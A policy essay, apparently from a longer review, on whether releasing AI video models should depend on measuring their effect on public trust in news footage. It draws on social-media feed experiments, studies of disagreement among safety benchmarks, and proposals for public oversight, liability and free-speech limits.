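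The project had unusually good safeguards. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, Meta paid the costs but did not pay the outside academics, and the academics had final say over the content of the papers. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison served as an independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what data existed, while the academics could request only data they had heard of.

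### Reordering feeds on X without X

For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) altered volunteers' feeds on X without the platform's involvement. They built a browser extension that intercepted each feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model scored each political post for hostility towards the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes. The extension moved high-scoring posts down the feed for one group and added more of them near the top for another. The 1,256 volunteers used their altered feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

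Participants' feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, warming when they saw fewer hostile posts and cooling when they saw more. Americans' feelings had cooled by roughly that much over three years. The effect is surprisingly large for ten days of rearranged posts, although nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the ones from Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to one kind of post that they had reason to think was harmful. The Facebook experiments changed exposure to whole categories, such as reshared posts, which mixed hostile material with harmless posts such as birthday photographs. The platforms and elections also differed. An AI evaluator who uses a broad measure of exposure, such as the number of synthetic clips in a feed, could therefore miss the effect of the few clips that matter.

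Researchers could build a similar browser extension to study synthetic video before a new model comes out. They might move clips from existing video generators down the feeds of half their volunteers, then test how well all the volunteers can tell real flood footage from fakes. They wouldn't need any developer or platform to agree. But the extension would have to recognise AI-made clips reliably, and most people watch videos in phone apps, which browser extensions can't alter.

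### Why the effect on society is still unsettled

All of these experiments compare people in the same country at the same time. Suppose newspapers have learned that angry headlines do well on Facebook, and write more of them. Someone whose feed shows the newest posts first will still see angry headlines, and so will someone who has left Facebook and reads a printed newspaper. Because of the spillover problem already described, the experimenters would find no difference between the groups they compare, even if Facebook had made the whole press angrier.

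Three months is also short compared with the years people had already spent on these platforms. By the autumn of 2020, most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump. If the platforms had already shaped those opinions, removing their influence for three months might have shown no effect.

An experiment on X provides some evidence for this. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues. Those who made the opposite switch did not move back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching. Neither switch detectably changed polarization.

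If AI has effects of this kind, a developer would have to measure them by comparing people who have just started using its model with people who have not yet used it, a group that shrinks every month after release. Taking the model away from some users and seeing whether they recover would not show what it had done. A promise to withdraw a model if trust falls may also be less useful than it seems, because trust might not return after the withdrawal.

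## Objections to making release depend on measurement

Some critics would say that test results should not decide a release even if the developer ran the bulk tests, the month-long trial and the baseline survey, and let outsiders check all of it. They worry less about sample sizes and spillover than about which questions measurement can settle and who gets to do the measuring.

### What a trust score measures

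Construct validity is hard to check when people dispute what is being measured, as they do with trust in news. More than eighty years of research have produced no agreed definition or measure of it, according to a review cited in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). Many researchers just ask people to rate their trust on a scale. The critics say that anyone who turns such a disputed idea into a pass mark has made a value judgement that the score hides.

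Ordinary safety tests already have this problem. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts of five popular benchmarks from their scorers (the grading model and its instructions) and tried every combination on 13 open models. For one set of prompts, the scorers rated between 12% and 97% of the same answers unsafe. The 97% came from an old grader that flagged almost anything resembling an answer, but the other four still ranged from 12% to 45%. Two of those four used different but reasonable definitions of "unsafe". One counted only answers with specific harmful details, while the other counted any answer that raised an ethical concern.

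The benchmarks agreed fairly well on which models were worse at refusing to help with fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their rankings. For political campaigning, the tested category closest to public information, the correlation was only 0.37. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar disagreement in a larger set of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The model rankings from a common test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several aspects.

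Many benchmark designers never define what they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or none. Only 38% of safety benchmarks tie their definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026).

The choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to harm or improve trust. Suppose that during a trial of a new video model, the share of genuine clips that volunteers accept falls from 70% to 62%, and the share of fakes they accept falls from 50% to 40%.

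| Measure | Start | End | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips accepted | 70% | 62% | Harmful |
| Fakes rejected | 50% | 60% | Beneficial |
| Discernment (genuine clips accepted minus fakes accepted) | 20 points | 22 points | Slightly beneficial |
| Correct judgements, if 5% of clips are fake | 69% | 62% | Harmful |
| Correct judgements, if half of clips are fake | 60% | 61% | Slightly beneficial |

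Researchers use measures like all of these. The volunteers' judgement has improved overall only if more than 44% of the clips they come across in daily life are fake. If 5% are fake, the model does more good than harm only if being fooled by a fake is at least 15 times as bad as disbelieving something real. Someone who investigates fraud might accept that ratio, but a fire service would not, and a regulator cannot choose between them by collecting more data.

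*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this conflict in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Some participants watched a two-minute video about how people can use AI to make political disinformation, and then all of them judged four genuine and four AI-made news items. The odds of calling an item fake, whether it was genuine or false, were about 16% higher among people who had seen the video than among people who had seen none. Those who had seen it were no better at telling the two apart. The video would therefore count as a success if researchers measured only how many fakes people rejected, but as a failure if they measured only how much real news people accepted. The effect was small, and a separate index of people's bias towards answering "fake" did not differ detectably between the groups.

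What people say can also conflict with what they do. The German readers in the experiment by Campante and colleagues reported less trust in their newspaper and then visited it more. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), a study of only 40 people, found that a one-line notice about AI use in an article did not change readers' scores on a trust questionnaire but made them check sources more often. The extra checking could reflect distrust or good habits.

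The best reply comes from the social sciences, where researchers have measured disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend separating four things that AI evaluators often conflate. For confidence in video, the broad idea would be everything people mean by trusting what they see. The explicit definition might be "how readily people act on genuine footage of an emergency". The instrument would be a survey with a fixed set of clips, and the measurement would be the resulting 62%. This separation lets a flood victim with no knowledge of statistics object to the definition, and lets a statistician object to the survey without reopening the argument about what trust is.

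The value judgement remains, but people can see it and dispute it. A regulator could also fix the definition before anyone sees the results and require developers to report the results of the other measures, much as Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend for safety scores. If defensible measures still disagree, the measurement hasn't settled the question and someone has to decide it openly. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measurement must be, though they want a higher standard where more is at stake. None of this helps much if the developer alone chooses the definition, since it could choose discernment as the definition and pass.

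### Governing instead of predicting

Berman, Cooper and colleagues, in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, doubt that evaluators should try to predict social effects at all. They criticise the standard lists of AI's possible impacts, which place items such as "trust in media and information" and "intellectual property and ownership" side by side. Such lists encourage developers to treat the items as separate quantities that they can predict and trade off against one another.

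Berman and colleagues argue that governments and affected communities should set up ways to oversee AI and hold developers to account before anyone relies on evaluations. They give three reasons. First, a social effect depends on the application and the setting, so a general prediction about a model is hard to make and impossible to verify. Second, some effects can't be measured on a common scale. For example, a developer can improve a model's performance in an Indigenous language by collecting more data, but some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data and passing it on to their children than about access to language technology. Berman and colleagues think such communities should make that choice, and that AI developers are badly placed to make it for them. Third, whoever decides which effects to measure has power over which concerns count.

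The evidence on the liar's dividend supports the first part. False denials persuaded some Americans but hardly any of the Sudanese commenters, so a single forecast for "society" would have been wrong in at least one country.

But the people who govern need predictions too. If a citizens' panel had to decide whether the company in the flood story could release its model, its members would want to know what the model was likely to do, and they would later need a way to measure whether their decision had worked. Berman and colleagues accept that evaluations can inform governance, and they leave the practical design to others. Their approach also works better for a language community, which may already have its own institutions, than for confidence in video, where everyone is affected.

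Smuha offers a more concrete design, borrowed from European environmental law. She wants mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, an agency that monitors AI's effects on society as the European Environment Agency monitors pollution, and rights to information, participation and access to the courts that don't require proof of personal harm. These rights would address what she calls the egocentrism problem, in which a person may agree to a practice that benefits them while the harm falls on others. For example, someone who makes a joke video consents to the app's terms, but can't consent for the next person who films a real flood.

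The monitoring agency Smuha proposes would still need something to measure. She acknowledges that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but she points to existing indexes that divide the rule of law into more concrete elements. Her proposal therefore keeps measurement and moves much of the control over it from companies to public bodies. This addresses the complaint about power better than giving up on prediction would, although governments have their own interests in how much people trust official information.

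### Whether safety belongs to the model

Testing before release may also examine the wrong thing. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think companies invest so much in attacking their own models before release, and policymakers look for a computing threshold above which models become dangerous, because both mistakenly assume that safety is a property of models.

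A film student and a hoaxer could ask a video model for the same clip of a flooded high street. The clip is harmless in the student's film but may do a great deal of harm on a local news page during a storm. A grader who sees only the clip can't tell the two cases apart, however good the grading policy is. If harm depends on the setting, platforms that label clips and newsrooms that check them may be better defences than testing before release.

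McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. By contrast, safety work on the most advanced AI models mostly concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket conclusion. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, so each should be applied at the right stage. For example, a platform can find a video's invisible mark of origin only if the generator put it there. If a developer publishes the files of a model that doesn't add such a mark, nobody downstream can reliably add it to what people make with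 the model.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most harms, a developer still has work to do before release. It could give platforms, newsrooms and emergency services sample clips a few weeks early so they can update their detectors and procedures. It could upload clips to the main platforms to find out whether the marks survive. It could also pay for a drill in which a fire service's control room receives genuine flood videos mixed with clips from the unreleased model, and observers record how long staff take to act on the genuine ones. The drill would test the control room as much as the model, which this objection implies is needed.

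Relying on downstream defences would force a local newspaper to pay for checks that other people's products had made necessary. A witness without the backing of a newspaper or platform could not pay for any checks.

### Delay and default assumptions

Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, thought that risk assessment could become an excuse for doing nothing. Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* quotes him calling it "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". In his view, experts try to be precise about something that can't be precise, and each refinement gives them a reason to postpone action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. An AI company could always ask for one more trial, and it would have replaced the model by the time the results came in. Editors who already spend hours checking viewers' footage can tell that something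 has changed without a national survey.

Bogen adds that measurement can be captured, because "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions" without having to make an openly political argument. One of her examples is President Trump's order to reconsider the radiation model. Another is the US Environmental Protection Agency, where a deputy administrator told staff to stop using the programme that had produced the government's authoritative assessments of individual chemicals for nearly forty years. The agency's policy offices would assess the chemicals instead.

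AI developers have a similar advantage, because they know their systems best and run most of the tests. Whatever its trial had found, a company could report almost no effect on trust by assuming that its users would otherwise have made the same clips with a rival's model.

Acting without measurement also has drawbacks. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law, forbade any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Officials could not delay a ban to work out how much of an additive people would eat. The law led to the sweetener bans mentioned earlier. Critics called the bans an overreaction, while public health advocates replied that better methods were revealing harms that had always existed.

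A cautious regulator with weak evidence can block more harmless models than damaging ones. Suppose one in ten new models would seriously damage public trust, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Out of 100 models, a regulator that blocked every flagged model would block 8 damaging ones and 18 harmless ones. Some of the 18 might have improved public information, since the chatbots in NPR and NewsGuard's test handled foreign propaganda better than search engines did.

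A regulator could demand less evidence for measures that are inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as a baseline survey or a mark of origin, and more for refusing a release. It can also limit delay by setting a deadline. If nobody can estimate a model's effect by then, the law has to specify whether the release goes ahead, and that default may matter more than any assumption used in the estimate. Developers will want the default to favour release, which their critics will oppose.

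Bogen would apply the Red Book's separation of risk assessment from risk management to AI, so that whoever accepts a risk has to defend accepting it as a choice. She also wants public interest groups to invest in technical measurement work, since companies will otherwise set the terms. She thinks that better measurement won't end the dispute, and that experts who dismiss the public's concerns will lose its trust even when their numbers are right.

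### One developer's share

A developer can fairly ask why it should answer for a harm that thousands of companies and millions of users produce together. Smuha finds this difficulty at three levels: among the components of one system, among the people in one organisation, and among all the organisations that use similar systems. At the last level, she notes, the harm may have no single cause. Refusing to release the newest model because confidence in video is already low would be unfair in the same way as refusing the newest quarry.

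The objection is strong against making one developer liable for the whole harm, but weaker against giving every developer the same duty. Many countries, for example, test cars' exhaust emissions. No single car causes a city's smog, and a car can fail the test without proof that its fumes made a particular person ill. Most people seem to find this fair because the rule applies to all drivers and each is responsible only for their own car.

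A similar rule for video models would need something to measure in each model, as emissions tests measure a car's exhaust. For example, a developer could test before release what share of a model's clips keep their mark of origin after someone crops, compresses and reposts them. The government could then charge companies for national surveys of trust in proportion to the number of clips their models make, so a company that made 40% of the clips would pay 40% of the cost.

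Giving every company the same duties doesn't limit their combined effect, however. Every car in a city can pass its emissions test while the smog gets worse because there are more cars. To cap the combined effect of all video models, a government would have to restrict some companies for reasons beyond their own conduct, which would raise the question of fairness again.

### Lawful speech

Bogen concedes that restricting generative AI affects free expression in a way that restricting industrial chemicals does not. Laws against defamation or threats apply to particular statements. The clip of the dog on the tractor is lawful and harms no one, and a state that suppressed it would silence one person because of what millions of others had posted.

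Governments sometimes limit lawful speech because of its combined effect. Many countries cap what candidates can spend on election campaigns, even though each advertisement would be legal on its own. The US Supreme Court struck down such limits in 1976, so democracies disagree about whether the principle is acceptable even in elections.

Using trust as the measure makes the problem worse, because accurate speech can lower trust. A chatbot that correctly explains a newspaper's mistakes will make some readers trust the paper less. Good satire and honest reports about police misconduct will also lower some readers' trust in their subjects.

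Filters that remove suspect material can also remove things people want. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a system that measures demeaning text to suppress it, but also blocks members of the groups concerned when they ask for help writing about their own lives. Such errors would probably be worst in politics. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers often disagreed about answers on race and politics. In these answers, a model may decline a request but still explain the subject, and some scorers flagged even those refusals.

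The usual answer to the free-speech objection is to regulate the product rather than its users' speech. A mark of origin doesn't stop anyone from posting a joke, and it can show that a clip is AI-made without recording who made it. Surveys, usage reports and advance notice to newsrooms don't directly restrict speech either. The objection is much stronger against refusing a release, because that would prevent all the lawful videos people might have made with the model, to avoid an effect that nobody could trace to any one video.
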